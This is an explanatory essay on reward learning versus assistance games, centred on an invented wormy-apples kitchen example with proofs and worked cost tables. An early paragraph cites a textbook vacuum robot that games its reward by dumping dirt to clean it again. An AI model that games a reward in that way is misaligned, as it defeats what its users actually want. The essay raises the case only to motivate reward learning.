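# The wormy apples example: assistance compared with learning a reward first and acting on it afterwards

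## The kitchen story and the two designs it compares

The wormy apples example comes from *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, a 2020 paper by Rohin Shah and nine co-authors from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, based at the University of California, Berkeley. A robot is cooking for someone. Some of the apples may have worms in them, and the robot does not know what the person would want done about that. The paper compares two ways of building a machine that helps a person when it does not fully know what they want. In reward learning, the machine first learns what the person wants and then acts on what it has learned. In assistance, a single process handles both learning and acting, so the machine can keep learning while it works, or put off learning until it needs to know.

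Both designs respond to an older problem, the difficulty of writing a reward function by hand. A reward function is a rule that scores outcomes by how much the person wants them, and reinforcement learning needs one to train a system by trial and error. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example of how such a rule can go wrong. If a vacuum-cleaning robot earns reward for cleaning up dirt, its best strategy is to repeatedly dump the dirt out and clean it up again. Shah said more generally, in an April 2022 interview on the podcast TalkRL, that a hand-written reward function has to be right in every situation that could arise, and that nobody checks them all. So researchers have looked for ways to let machines learn the reward function from people.

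### The robot and the apples

The details below are a reconstruction with made-up options and numbers, and do not come from the paper. Suppose the person wants a wormy apple either thrown away whole or trimmed, with the worm cut out and the good flesh used. The person knows which, but the robot does not. The Greek letter θ (theta) stands for this unknown, which determines the person's true reward function. If θ is "throw away", a dessert containing trimmed apples scores badly however it tastes, and if θ is "trim", throwing out good fruit lowers the score. A realistic θ would also cover sugar, portion sizes and everything else the person cares about, and worms would be a very small part of it.

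A policy is a rule that says what to do after each possible history of events. The robot has three to choose from:

- Ask about worms at the start, before touching an apple, and follow the answer.
- Start cooking, and ask only if a worm turns up.
- Never ask, and go by the best guess.

The second policy shows why the definition mentions histories. The robot's next step depends on whether its knife has just hit a worm, and the step after that depends on what the person said. The best policy depends on how common worms are and how bad an interruption or a wrong guess would be.

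The robot also needs some way to hold an opinion about θ. It starts with probabilities, say even odds between "throw away" and "trim", and revises them as evidence comes in. The revised probabilities are its posterior. A direct answer would settle the matter almost completely, but the robot can also learn from things the person does without meaning to tell it anything. Suppose it sees the person drop a bruised apple into the compost. To get anything out of that, the robot needs a human model, an assumption about how the person behaves for each value of θ. Say the model is that people who throw away wormy apples also throw away bruised ones eight times in ten, while people who trim do so twice in ten. Bayes' rule then gives

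(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

so the robot now puts 80% on "throw away". If the human model is wrong, the 80% is wrong too, and nothing in the arithmetic will warn the robot of it.

### Two modules or one policy

On TalkRL, Shah describes the reward-learning design as two separate modules. The first interacts with the person to try to figure out what they want, then passes its estimate of the reward function to the second. The second acts to get as much reward as it can according to that estimate. After the handover, the system can no longer ask the person anything.

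In the kitchen, this means the robot can follow the first policy or the third. The first module may ask about worms before the cooking starts, or it may leave the subject alone. If it leaves the subject alone and a worm turns up, the second module can only guess. "Start cooking, and ask only if a worm turns up" has no place in the design, because it mixes a cooking step with a question. (The paper proves that assistance turns into exactly this arrangement when all communication has to end before any action on the world begins.)

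The reward-learning robot can take its uncertainty about the reward into account when it acts. Its first module can pass the second a full set of probabilities over reward functions, and the second can then maximize the expected reward or guard against the worst case. Shah similarly remarks that inverse reinforcement learning, the family of methods that infer a reward function from someone's behaviour, does not have to produce a single confident answer, although many of the deep-learning versions do. But even if the robot is unsure about worms, it has no way to plan on finding out later.

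An assistance robot uses a single policy both to learn what the person wants and to act on it. Its designers build in the assumption that there is a true reward function, fixed by θ, that the person knows θ, and that the person's behaviour depends on it. The robot treats the person as part of its environment, like the oven, except that watching the person gives evidence about θ. It aims to do well on the true reward function, which it cannot observe. The robot will therefore put effort into learning about θ to the extent that this leads to better cooking, without a separate instruction to find out what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note the same property in their version, where the shared reward gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn.

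So asking becomes another action the robot can take, like peeling or slicing, and the middle policy is available again. Normally, one part of the system learns about the reward function and another part plans and acts. Shah thinks the benefits come from combining the two. The robot can then make plans that depend on something it doesn't know yet but expects to learn.

### How a system is trained and what it does when running

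The most familiar way of learning from people today is training on human feedback. People compare two samples of a system's behaviour, demonstrate a task, or correct a mistake, and an algorithm adjusts the system to fit. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) set out a research programme for a two-step version, which learns a reward function from interaction with the user and then optimizes it with reinforcement learning. This looks a lot like the two-module robot, as the host of TalkRL suggested. Shah agreed that people often have it in mind, but said that feedback methods concern how one trains a system, while the 2020 paper is mostly about what the system does once it is running.

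Learning a reward first and then training on it doesn't determine whether the robot will ask questions while it cooks. Both steps of the 2018 method happen during training, and they produce a policy. That policy might cook straight through on a fixed guess, or it might stop at the first worm and ask, if the people giving feedback preferred robots that did so. Shah says that human feedback can train either kind of system.

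Recent work makes this easier to believe. *ADAPT* (2025) uses preference-based training to teach a language model to ask useful questions during a task and adjust its actions to the answers. The trained model satisfied new users' preferences at a rate 8.6% higher than the untrained one. *PACT* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a robot's assistant to choose, at set points in its work, between asking and carrying on, with a penalty for needless questions and a larger one for not asking when it should. Both systems behave like an assistance robot, at least on the surface, but this doesn't establish whether anything inside them keeps track of θ.

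The case for assistance is therefore distinct from the case against training on human feedback, although the literature sometimes conflates them. *AssistanceZero* (2025) presents assistance games, in which human and machine are two players with one reward function, as an alternative paradigm for training AI assistants, and argues that they avoid drawbacks of reinforcement learning from human feedback. That may well be true of feedback as companies usually collect it. Shah's claim is a different one, and it would hold even if every assistance robot were produced by training on human feedback. Stuart Russell, who directs CHAI and is a co-author of the 2020 paper, also emphasizes what happens while the system is running. In *Progress Report* (2020), he writes that a key characteristic of CHAI's approach is that information about preferences flows from human to machine "at runtime".

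Because of this focus, the paper gives little guidance on how to build such a system in practice. Shah says that he and his co-authors wrote down some mathematics and asked whether people would want the agent that is optimal for it.

### Three benefits, and where the apples belong

On TalkRL Shah claims three benefits for assistance:

1. The robot can make plans that depend on answers it will only get later, for example by making a pie crust now and asking Alice about the filling when she comes home from the office.
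2. The robot can limit its questions to those that matter for what it is actually going to do.
3. The robot can learn from the person's ordinary actions and help within the same task, for example by fetching the mixing bowl when it sees someone getting out the ingredients for a pie.

The wormy apples fit best under the second benefit, though this placement is an interpretation, since Shah illustrates that benefit in the interview with a different story. In that story, a new household robot starts by learning θ. It asks what time its owner likes to eat dinner, which is a sensible question. Some questions later it asks what colour the owner would paint the house, and then where the owner would prefer to hide if aliens arrived from Mars. Every answer would teach the robot something true about the owner's reward function, but the later situations will probably never come up, and a module whose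 only task is to learn θ can't take that into account. Only the module that acts predicts that Martians are unlikely to arrive and that nothing the robot plans to do depends on them.

The question about worms is a milder case of the same problem. The answer is useful only if the apples have worms, so a robot that asks about every bag resembles the one that asks about Martians, though only a little, because apples sometimes do have worms.

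The apple example differs from the first benefit in why the robot waits to ask, although "start cooking, and ask only if a worm turns up" is also a plan that depends on a future answer. In the pie story, the robot is certain to need Alice's answer and waits only because she is out. The person in the apple story may be standing right there, but the robot holds back because the question may never matter.

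Shah says that both designs allow active learning, in which the robot picks its own questions, so asking questions does not by itself distinguish them. Reward-learning researchers have become good at active learning. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use the robot's uncertainty to choose which comparisons to show a person, and add an explanation of what to pay attention to. In simulation, the better-targeted questions beat the standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few. But these questions target gaps in the robot's knowledge of the reward function. Whether a gap will affect this afternoon's cooking is separate information, which a two-module robot holds in the module that chooses actions.

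A designer could give the first module some of that information by hand, for example by restricting it to questions about food. That would rule out questions about Martians, but it would help much less with the question about worms. Whether that question is worth asking depends on the particular apples on the counter, and the robot learns about those by cutting them open.

### Where the paper came from

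*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014), the earliest work that Shah credits, already uses a kitchen example. It describes an assistant that can see everything a person does but not the person's goal, such as the dish they intend to cook. The two take turns, and either may pass. The assistant tries to maximize the total reward as the person would count it, and its policy has to depend on the whole history because any earlier action may be a clue to the goal. Formally, this is a special case of a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a sequential decision problem in which part of the state, here the goal, is hidden. Fern and colleagues built assistants on this model for two game-like environments and for finding folders on a desktop computer, and report that the assistants substantially reduced users' effort.

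In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which replaced the hidden goal with the more general θ. The 2014 model treats the person's behaviour as part of the environment, while the 2016 model makes the person a second player who can choose actions in order to teach. In their example, someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible while the robot watches teaches it poorly, and would do better to explain the steps and show the robot where the spare coffee is. Lawrence Chan, a co-author of the 2020 paper, looks back on this work in *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*. As he recalls it, the goal was a policy that properly assisted the human, rather than a correct reward function and a separate policy to optimize it.

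The 2020 paper draws on both predecessors. It keeps θ and puts the person back into the environment, so the robot is the only decision-maker. CHAI's report of September 30, 2020 lists an "Assistance POMDP paper", evidently this one, as under review and not yet public. In the same entry, Russell describes assistance POMDPs as a restricted form of the general assistance game and says they and a companion framework cover a great many existing methods for learning preferences.

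Shah told TalkRL that the two earlier papers had already proposed the models, and that his paper was meant to explain why he was so keen on them compared with other things the field could be doing.

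## Why learning first and acting later is a special case of assistance

In a shared notation, reward learning is assistance with two added restrictions, so the best assistance policy never scores lower than the best reward-learning policy. The proof is short, but it depends on several conditions that are easy to overlook.

### The parts of an assistance problem

*AssistanceZero* defines an assistance game by the parts below. The kitchen examples are additions.

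- S is the set of states of the world. A kitchen state records which apples the robot has cut, whether a worm is showing, and whether a question is waiting for an answer.
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions open to the human and the robot. Asking belongs to Aᴿ and answering to Aᴴ.
- Θ is the set of values θ could have, here "throw away" and "trim".
- p(s₁, θ) is the probability distribution that supplies the starting state and θ. It contains the robot's prior, its probabilities over θ before any evidence.
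- p(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) is the probability that the world moves from state s to state s′ when the two players take these actions.
- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is the reward, which both players share. The robot doesn't observe it along the way, since otherwise it could work out θ from its own score.
- γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

A human model πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) gives the probability of each human action in each state for each θ. It looks only at the current state, which is why a pending question has to leave a trace there. The robot's policy πᴿ(aᴿ | h) depends on the whole history h but not on θ. The score of a pair of policies is the expected discounted sum of rewards:

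J(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴿₜ; θ) ]

For a given πᴴ, a robot policy that makes J as large as possible is a best response.

The hidden-goal model of Fern and colleagues has nearly the same parts, with a finite set of goals in place of Θ. The main difference is that the person's policy is part of the problem's definition. That policy "need not be optimal in any sense", so the model can describe a forgetful or clumsy cook as easily as an expert. In the newer notation, the game's definition doesn't include the person's policy, πᴴ, and one can look for either the robot's best response to a particular person or the best pair of policies.

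### Turning the person into part of the environment

*AssistanceZero* credits the 2020 paper with showing that finding a best response to a fixed human model amounts to solving a POMDP. Shah sketched the conversion on TalkRL. It takes four steps in the notation above.

1. Replace each state s by the pair (s, θ). Nature draws the pair once from p(s₁, θ), and θ then stays the same for the whole task.
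2. Remove the human as a player by averaging over what she might do. The probability of moving from (s, θ) to (s′, θ) after robot action aᴿ is Σ πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) p(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), where the sum runs over her actions. The probability of moving to a different θ is zero.
3. Let the robot observe the new world state and what the person did, but not θ.
4. Average the reward over her actions in the same way.

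The remaining problem has one decision-maker and one hidden quantity. Fern and colleagues suggest picturing it as a collection of ordinary decision problems, one for each goal. The assistant faces one of these problems but cannot see which, because they all look alike to it.

The robot's probabilities b(θ) change by Bayes' rule whenever the person acts:

new b(θ) ∝ b(θ) × πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ)

The transition probabilities cancel because apples and ovens behave the same way whatever the person wants. In the earlier bruised apple example, 0.8 and 0.2 were the values of πᴴ for the two kinds of person.

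The conversion needs a fixed πᴴ because step 2 would otherwise have no number to use. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) calls it a distinctive feature of assistance games that how the robot's belief changes depends on the person's entire policy as well as on the action the robot saw. Composting one bruised apple is strong evidence if people who trim would rarely do it, but no evidence if everyone would. An earlier reduction to a POMDP, by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, doesn't fix the human in advance. Instead, an imaginary coordinator chooses policies for both players. That reduction is better suited to asking how the two could best cooperate than to asking what a robot should do with the person it actually has.

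A human model may also need memory. In the building game used to test *AssistanceZero*, a model that used the history predicted real players better than one that used only the current state. The conversion still works if the state includes the relevant history, but this makes the state much larger.

The worms also fit the 2020 definition, either as a chance event that happens when the apple is cut or as a fact about the apple that the robot cannot yet see. The second reading fits because, as Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) note in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, the definition allows a partly hidden world, although the 2020 paper doesn't study what follows from that.

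### The two restrictions

The host of TalkRL said he had puzzled over the paper's statement that two-phase communicative assistance is equivalent to reward learning. Shah replied that "two-phase" and "communicative" have technical definitions but mean roughly what one would expect.

In a communicative game, the human's choice of action does not affect the transitions, as Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) explain in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, which uses the 2020 definition. The human can therefore talk, point or answer, but can't cook. Dropping a bruised apple into the compost would break this rule, because it changes the kitchen as well as giving the robot information.

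"Two-phase" means that communication about θ must come before work on the world. The person's actions in the second phase carry no information about θ.

### Planning with the average reward

The proof uses a result about planning under uncertainty from *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007). Suppose a robot is unsure which of many reward functions is the true one and will get no further evidence. It can average the reward functions, weighting each by its probability, and plan as if the average were the true reward, so it doesn't need to keep track of the whole distribution while it plans.

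This works because the value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward. Write R as a list of numbers, one per state, and let w(π) list how often policy π is expected to visit each state, with later visits discounted. The value of π is then the product w(π) · R, and

E[ w(π) · R ] = w(π) · E[R]

The visits don't depend on which R is true, so they can be moved outside the expectation. The policy that maximizes the right-hand side is the best policy for the average reward, so that policy must also maximize the left-hand side.

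Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply this to an office-supplies example with a learning phase and a deployment phase. A person's preference for paperclips over staples is given by a number θ between 0 and 1, and p paperclips and q staples are worth θp + (1 − θ)q. In the learning phase, she makes two items while the robot watches. In the deployment phase, the robot makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose she makes two staples, which people do under the human model when θ is below 1/3. The robot started with a uniform prior over θ, so its posterior is uniform from 0 to 1/3. It can act as though θ were 1/6, the mean of that posterior. At that value, 90 staples are worth 75, 50 of each item are worth 50, and 90 paperclips are worth 15, so the robot makes staples.

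### The proof in both directions

This is a reconstruction, and the published proof may differ in detail. A reward-learning problem consists of a world to act in, a prior over θ, a set of questions, a model of how the person answers them, and a limit of n questions. A solution consists of a rule for choosing the questions and a rule for turning the resulting posterior into a policy for the world. Its score is the expected reward by the person's own standard, minus any penalty for asking.

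Given such a problem, one can build a matching assistance problem. For the first n steps, the robot can only ask questions, the person can only answer them, and the world does not change. From step n + 1 on, the robot can take the actions of the original world, and the person can only stay silent. This assistance problem is two-phase and communicative by construction. Its robot faces the same choices with the same consequences as the two modules did, so a best solution to either problem is also a best solution to the other.

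For the opposite direction, start with any two-phase communicative assistance problem. During the first phase the robot asks questions q₁ to qₙ and receives answers c₁ to cₙ. Its posterior is then proportional to

p(θ) × πᴴ(c₁ | q₁, θ) × … × πᴴ(cₙ | qₙ, θ)

In the second phase this posterior can't change, because the person's actions no longer carry information about θ, the world's transitions don't depend on θ, and the robot doesn't see its reward. The average-reward step therefore applies, and the robot does best in this phase by following the optimal policy for the average reward. That policy depends on the conversation only through the posterior, so we can split the robot into one module that talks and another that receives the posterior and acts, without making it perform any worse.

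The match is exact only when the reward learner's first module chooses questions by how much they improve the final result, which requires accounting for how the second module will use the answers. A first module that chooses questions only to reduce uncertainty about θ, like the one that asks about Martians, still corresponds to some two-phase policy, but usually not the best one. The same is true of a second module that guards against the worst case instead of maximizing expected reward.

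### Why averaging fails while answers can still come

If the person can still speak up, the robot's visits to different states depend on what she says, and what she says depends on θ. The list of visits is now w(π, θ), and the expectation no longer splits:

E[ w(π, θ) · R_θ ] is in general not equal to E[ w(π, θ) ] · E[ R_θ ]

The two sides differ by a covariance between what the robot does and what the person wants. This covariance is positive when the robot asks a question and follows the answer, but a planner that has already averaged the rewards treats it as zero.

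The office supplies example can illustrate this with numbers, though the option to ask and the arithmetic are additions to the original. Suppose the robot has seen no demonstration, so θ could be anything from 0 to 1, and it can learn the exact value before it starts by giving up 5 units of reward. Without asking, its best choice is to make 50 of each item, worth 50. If it asks, it can make 90 of whichever item she clearly prefers, or 50 of each when θ is near 1/2. That is worth about 67.8 on average, or 62.8 after subtracting the 5 units. But a planner that works with the average reward uses θ = 1/2 both before and after the question, so it counts the loss of 5 units but no benefit, and never asks.

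Averaging can mislead a robot even when it has no way to ask. Turner and colleagues study an assistant that learns the true reward function at some random moment it cannot influence, like an empty restaurant waiting for its first order. If the chance of learning it is p at each step, the assistant should behave until then as if its reward in state s were

(1 − p) × (average reward in s) + p × (average, over the possible reward functions, of the best score attainable from s)

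with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. The second term rewards the restaurant for keeping many dishes possible. As p shrinks towards zero that term vanishes, and planning with the average reward becomes correct again.

Alternating between the two modules doesn't solve the problem, for the same reason. Shah said on TalkRL that people often proposed doing this, for example with ten steps of reward learning, ten of control, then ten more of learning, and that the paper covers the idea to show why it doesn't work. During its turn, the control module still plans as though its current information were final. It may put the filling Alice most likely wants into her pie one step before the next round of questions begins.

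### The inequality and its conditions

Take a single assistance problem with a fixed human model. Let Π be the set of all policies open to the robot, and let Π₂ be the subset that finish learning about θ before they touch the world. A maximum over a set is at least as large as a maximum over any part of it, so

max J(πᴴ, πᴿ) over Π ≥ max J(πᴴ, πᴿ) over Π₂

An assistance robot can always copy a reward learner by asking all its questions first and then ignoring the person. It will do so when that is the best available plan. Assistance also covers robots whose modules take turns, since their policies belong to Π.

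Both sides of the comparison must use the same prior, human model and costs. If being interrupted halfway through a recipe annoys the cook more than answering questions beforehand, J must include that annoyance for both robots.

The gain is zero whenever some two-phase policy is already among the best. This can happen in several ways:

- The person is available only at the start, and her later behaviour reveals nothing.
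- Questions are free, and the robot can settle beforehand everything that might come up.
- The same course of action is best whatever the remaining answers would be.
- Every question costs more than its answer could be worth.

Otherwise the gain is positive, and its size in the kitchen depends on such things as how common worms are.

The inequality is less informative about people who change their behaviour to suit the robot. In the office-supplies example, a person with θ = 0.49 who considered only her own output would make two staples, worth 1.02 to her, rather than one of each item, worth 1. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that she should make one of each if she takes the robot's learning into account. She gives up 0.02, and the robot then makes 50 of each item, worth 50, instead of 90 staples, worth 45.9. She has a reason to teach the robot this way because it stops learning after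 her turn. If she could correct it later, she might not do so. A single human policy πᴴ may therefore describe her badly under one of the two designs. The inequality still holds if each robot is paired with the human policy that suits it best, because every pair available with the two-phase robot is also available with the other one. However, people may not settle on the best pair.

A classic theorem states that information never has negative value for a single decision-maker. But Emmons and colleagues prove that when a human and an assistant each see only part of the world, an optimal assistant must sometimes signal something only it knows by choosing an action that leaves the human less informed, even though an otherwise equivalent action would not. They recover a version of the theorem by comparing whole policies instead of single actions. The inequality above also compares the two designs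 by their whole policies.

Finally, the result concerns optimal agents, like the rest of the 2020 paper. Solving a POMDP exactly is usually impractical, so a real assistance robot will only approximate the best policy in Π, and the inequality doesn't guarantee that the approximation will do as well as a well-made reward learner. A robot that can ask at any time but plans badly might stop to ask about every apple, and its owner would be better off with one that asked about worms once, before it started.

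## Whether to ask, when to ask, and what to do meanwhile

How much an assistance robot gains in the kitchen depends on four numbers. Let p be the chance that a worm turns up, c the loss to the person from being asked a question, L the loss if the robot mishandles a wormy apple, and m the chance that its best guess about θ is wrong. The values here are invented, as are the losses assigned to Shah's stories further on.

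### One bag of apples

A robot that must finish talking before it cooks can either ask about worms or guess what to do if it finds one. If it asks, it loses c whether or not there are any worms. If it guesses, it loses something only when a worm turns up and the guess is wrong, so its average loss is pmL. The best two-phase policy therefore has an average loss of min(c, pmL).

An assistance robot can start cutting the apples and decide whether to ask only if it sees a worm. Asking then leads to a loss of c and guessing to an expected loss of mL, so the robot chooses whichever is smaller. Since it sees a worm with probability p, its expected loss overall is p·min(c, mL).

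Take p = 0.1, c = 1, L = 10 and m = 0.4. Asking first costs 1, guessing costs 0.4, and asking only when a worm appears costs 0.1. So the two-phase robot should guess, and it still loses four times as much as the assistance robot. The comparison changes with the chance of a worm:

| Chance of a worm | Ask first | Guess | Ask if a worm appears | Gain from assistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
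| 0.1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The gain is largest at p = c/(mL), where the two-phase robot does equally well by asking or guessing. If worms are rarer, a wrong guess seldom matters. If they are more common, the robot will probably need the answer anyway, and when every bag has a worm it may as well ask at the start. The gain also vanishes once m falls to 0.1, because guessing is then at least as good as asking, even after the robot has found a worm.

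All this assumes that a question carries the same penalty at any time, but it may be more of a burden to a cook who is busy with the dough. If the chance of a worm is one in ten, waiting is still the better plan even when the penalty for asking mid-recipe is almost four times the penalty for asking beforehand. If the chance is one in two, waiting is better only when the mid-recipe penalty is up to twice as large.

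### Fifty things that might come up

Worms are one of many things that can go wrong in a kitchen. Suppose there are 50 independent contingencies, each with a 2% chance of happening and the same c, L and m as before. The robot loses 50 if it asks about everything first. It loses an average of 50 × 0.02 × 4 = 4 if it guesses, and an average of 1 if it asks as needed, because on average one of the 50 happens. About 36% of the time none happens, and then the robot that asks as needed asks nothing.

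The robot that asks about house paint and Martians incurs the 50. On TalkRL, Shah says that a unified system wouldn't ask Alice about Martians until it learned that they were likely to land soon.

But a reward learner doesn't have to make this mistake. If its first module has the probability of each contingency, it can calculate before asking that each answer is worth only 0.08, while each question costs 1. It will then ask nothing, and its cost will fall from 50 to 4. The Martian story is therefore a fair criticism of a module designed only to learn θ, but less fair to reward learning done well. The remaining difference between 4 and 1 comes from timing, so better opening questions can't remove it.

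Many reward-learning methods ignore these probabilities. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) have a robot pick the question that gives the most information about the reward function, after subtracting a penalty for asking. They prove that such a robot should stop when no question gives enough information to outweigh its penalty. That is a sensible way to end a learning phase, but when the robot's odds are 60 to 40, an answer carries 0.97 bits whether it concerns worms or Martians. Faced with the 50 contingencies, this robot would ask about all of them or none, depending on how its designer had converted bits into minutes of the person's time.

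These numbers also depend on the contingencies being independent. If one general question, such as whether the person minds throwing food away, would settle all 50, asking it first means asking one question, while waiting until something happens means asking about 0.64 questions on average. Waiting then loses most of its advantage, so broad questions are better suited to the start of the job than narrow ones.

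### When nobody is there to answer

Now suppose the worm turns up while the person is out. The robot can guess, for an expected loss of mL, or it can set the apple aside, for a penalty of d, and ask later. Setting it aside is better when d + c is below mL, which here means d below 3.

The loss from waiting depends on how soon the person is likely to be back. Wang, Liu and Wang's *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models someone who is available in each period with probability a, so the expected wait is 1/a periods. If each period of waiting adds a loss of 0.5, it is worth waiting for a person who is available in one period out of four, since 2 + 1 is less than 4, but not for one who is available in one period out of ten, since 5 + 1 is more than 4.

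A two-phase robot would never set an apple aside for this reason. It can still be cautious, for example by planning for the fifth percentile of reward, as Shah suggests. It might leave out the wormy apple and serve a slightly smaller dessert if nobody would mind much. But if it kept the apple for later, it would incur d and still have to guess.

Shah's pie example applies the same idea on a larger scale. Alice may want apple, blueberry or cherry, and a guess would probably be wrong, but all three pies use the same crust. So the robot can make the crust while she is at the office and can't be reached, then ask about the filling when she gets home.

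To see what each part of the plan contributes, suppose the three fillings are equally likely to be the right one. A wrong filling reduces the reward by 10, a question by 1, and each hour the pie is late by 2. The crust takes an hour, and so do the filling and baking.

- If the robot guesses, the pie is ready when Alice arrives, at an expected loss of 6.7.
- If it waits for Alice before doing anything, the pie is two hours late, and the total cost is 5.
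- If it bakes a mixed-fruit pie that would disappoint her mildly whatever she wanted, the loss is, say, 4.
- If it makes the crust first and asks when she gets home, the pie is one hour late, and the total cost is 3.

A two-phase robot can follow any of these plans except the last. Its best choice is the mixed-fruit pie, a cautious plan for a robot that doesn't expect to learn anything more.

The robot can wait because making the crust doesn't commit it to a filling. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise with a bound. If C(t) is the share of the work up to time t that depended on the missing information, the value of an answer at time t is at most 1 − C(t) times its value at the start. For the pie, C(t) stays at zero until the filling goes in.

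They tested the idea on language-model agents by removing a piece of information from the instructions and supplying it partway through the task. On one set of tool-use tasks, agents that never learned what they were supposed to produce succeeded at least once in three tries 40% of the time. If they learned it a tenth of the way through, this rose to 78%, but at the 30% mark it was only 50%, and by 70% the information no longer helped. Information about which data to use lost its value more slowly. These results are a warning against reading the worm calculation as "always ask late". A robot that doesn't know which dish it is making should find out before it does anything that depends on the dish. (The experiment measured what an answer was worth, not what it cost to ask, since the missing information arrived without a question.)

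In 300 sessions where the agents were free to ask questions, none of the three models tested, all from late 2025, typically asked at a good moment. One never asked, and the other two asked their first question around the middle of the task on average.

Other work can also be a reason to ask sooner. The agents studied by Wang and colleagues lack information they certainly need, such as the longest delivery time that a purchasing manager will accept. An agent can search old orders for it, ask the manager, or get on with other work. In one example, a search has a 50% chance of finding the answer. An agent with nothing else to do should search first, and the manager answers half the time. An agent with one unit of other work should ask at once, and the manager answers 75% of the time. The manager can answer while the agent works, whereas a search would take time away from the work.

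This is compatible with not asking about worms until one turns up. The purchasing agent knows it needs the answer, but the cooking robot doesn't know that until it finds a worm. If it finds one while there are other apples to cut, it should ask immediately and keep cutting. Likewise, if Alice could answer messages at the office, the robot should write to her before it starts on the crust.

### Learning without asking

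The robot in Shah's mixing-bowl example helps without asking anything. It starts with jobs almost anyone would welcome, such as putting dirty dishes in the dishwasher, and fetches the bowl once it sees the person collecting ingredients. A reward learner could learn the same things by watching, but it would have to watch someone make a whole cake and could only help the next time. Shah adds that helping on the same occasion requires a confident guess, so the robot has to know enough about how the world works and what people are likely to want.

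In the apple example, this kind of learning lowers m. Say the robot starts with even odds, so that a guess about a wormy apple costs 5 on average. If it sees the person compost one bruised apple, m falls to 0.2, as in the earlier calculation, and a guess costs 2. It should still ask if it finds a worm. After a second bruised apple goes into the compost, the odds are 16 to 1 in favour of "throw away", and a guess costs about 0.6. That is less than the price of a question, so the robot should now throw wormy apples away without a word. (This treats the two apples as separate pieces of evidence and takes the human model to be right.)

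In *NOPA*, Puig, Shu and colleagues (2023) built a helper of this kind for simulated homes. In an earlier version of their test, the helper first watched a recording of the complete task, much as a reward learner would. They removed the recording, so the helper has to work out the goal while the other player is still pursuing it. It keeps a set of possible goals, predicts what the player would do next under each, and drops the goals that don't fit what the player does. To choose how to help, it scores each small job it could do by multiplying the chance that the job is needed by the time it would save, then subtracting the effort and any disturbance to the home.

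In Puig and colleagues' illustration, the helper sees someone pick up two forks. It infers that the person is setting two places, but can't tell whether at the dining table or the coffee table, so it hands over two plates instead of putting them on one of the tables. Like the crust, the plates are useful either way. This method beat all the alternatives that they tried, and *MindZero* (2026) still uses the method's planner to choose how to help.

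A robot can also act in ways that lead a person to reveal their goal. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026), a cooking robot chooses its steps partly to create situations in which people with different goals would do different things next, while still making progress on the meal. With up to 30 possible meals, it identified the right one earlier and more accurately than the comparison methods. One of those methods concentrated on gaining information and took many wrong cooking steps as a result.

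In the apple kitchen, the robot might put a bruised apple next to the person's chopping board and watch. Whatever the person does with it, m drops from 0.5 to 0.2 without anyone having to answer a question. A robot with separate modules for learning and acting is poorly suited to this, because only the acting module can move apples, and it doesn't choose actions for the information they would provide.

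The person can also help the robot learn what she wants. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) describes *ChefWorld*, a small test kitchen where a cook can't or won't tell the robot which meal she has in mind. If she knows the robot is unsure, she should choose steps that give it the information it needs to be useful. For example, if she is making soup and the robot expects salad, she might purée the tomatoes early, before the robot has chopped them all.

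### Taking turns

Letting the reward-learning and acting modules alternate closes some of the gap with assistance, although Shah rejects this fix on TalkRL. How much it closes depends on the length of the turns.

Suppose that each turn lasts ten steps, that a worm can turn up only while the robot is cutting, and that the robot has to deal with it in the next step. If the worm appears in the last of the ten acting steps, the learning module gets its turn in time to ask. If it appears in any of the other nine, the acting module has to guess. The expected cost is

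0.1 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 4) = 0.37

A robot that never asks loses 0.40 and an assistance robot loses 0.10, so alternating between learning and acting closes a tenth of the gap. If each turn lasted a single step, alternating would close the whole gap, provided the learning module can see the worm and doesn't ask when there isn't one. Shah's verdict therefore seems too harsh for the apples example if the turns are short.

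Switching often between learning and acting doesn't help when the robot has to prepare for an answer before it can ask. Suppose the fruit shop closes at six and Alice gets home at seven. Buying all three fruits instead of one reduces the reward by 2, and asking Alice reduces it by 1. This total loss of 3 removes the risk of a wrong filling, whereas buying only one fruit has an expected loss of 6.7. But the acting module's plan uses only one fruit, so under that plan the other two are a waste of money. By the time the learning module can ask Alice, the shop is closed and the robot may not have the fruit she wants. For the same reason, switching modules more often doesn't get the robot to set a wormy apple aside until it can ask about it.

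### Asking when the answer is worth the interruption

A better fix is to let the robot ask at any step, whenever the value of information exceeds the reward lost by asking. The value of information is the expected gain from choosing after an answer instead of before it. For each possible answer, the robot calculates how its probabilities would change and which action would then be best. It then compares the average result with the best it could do now.

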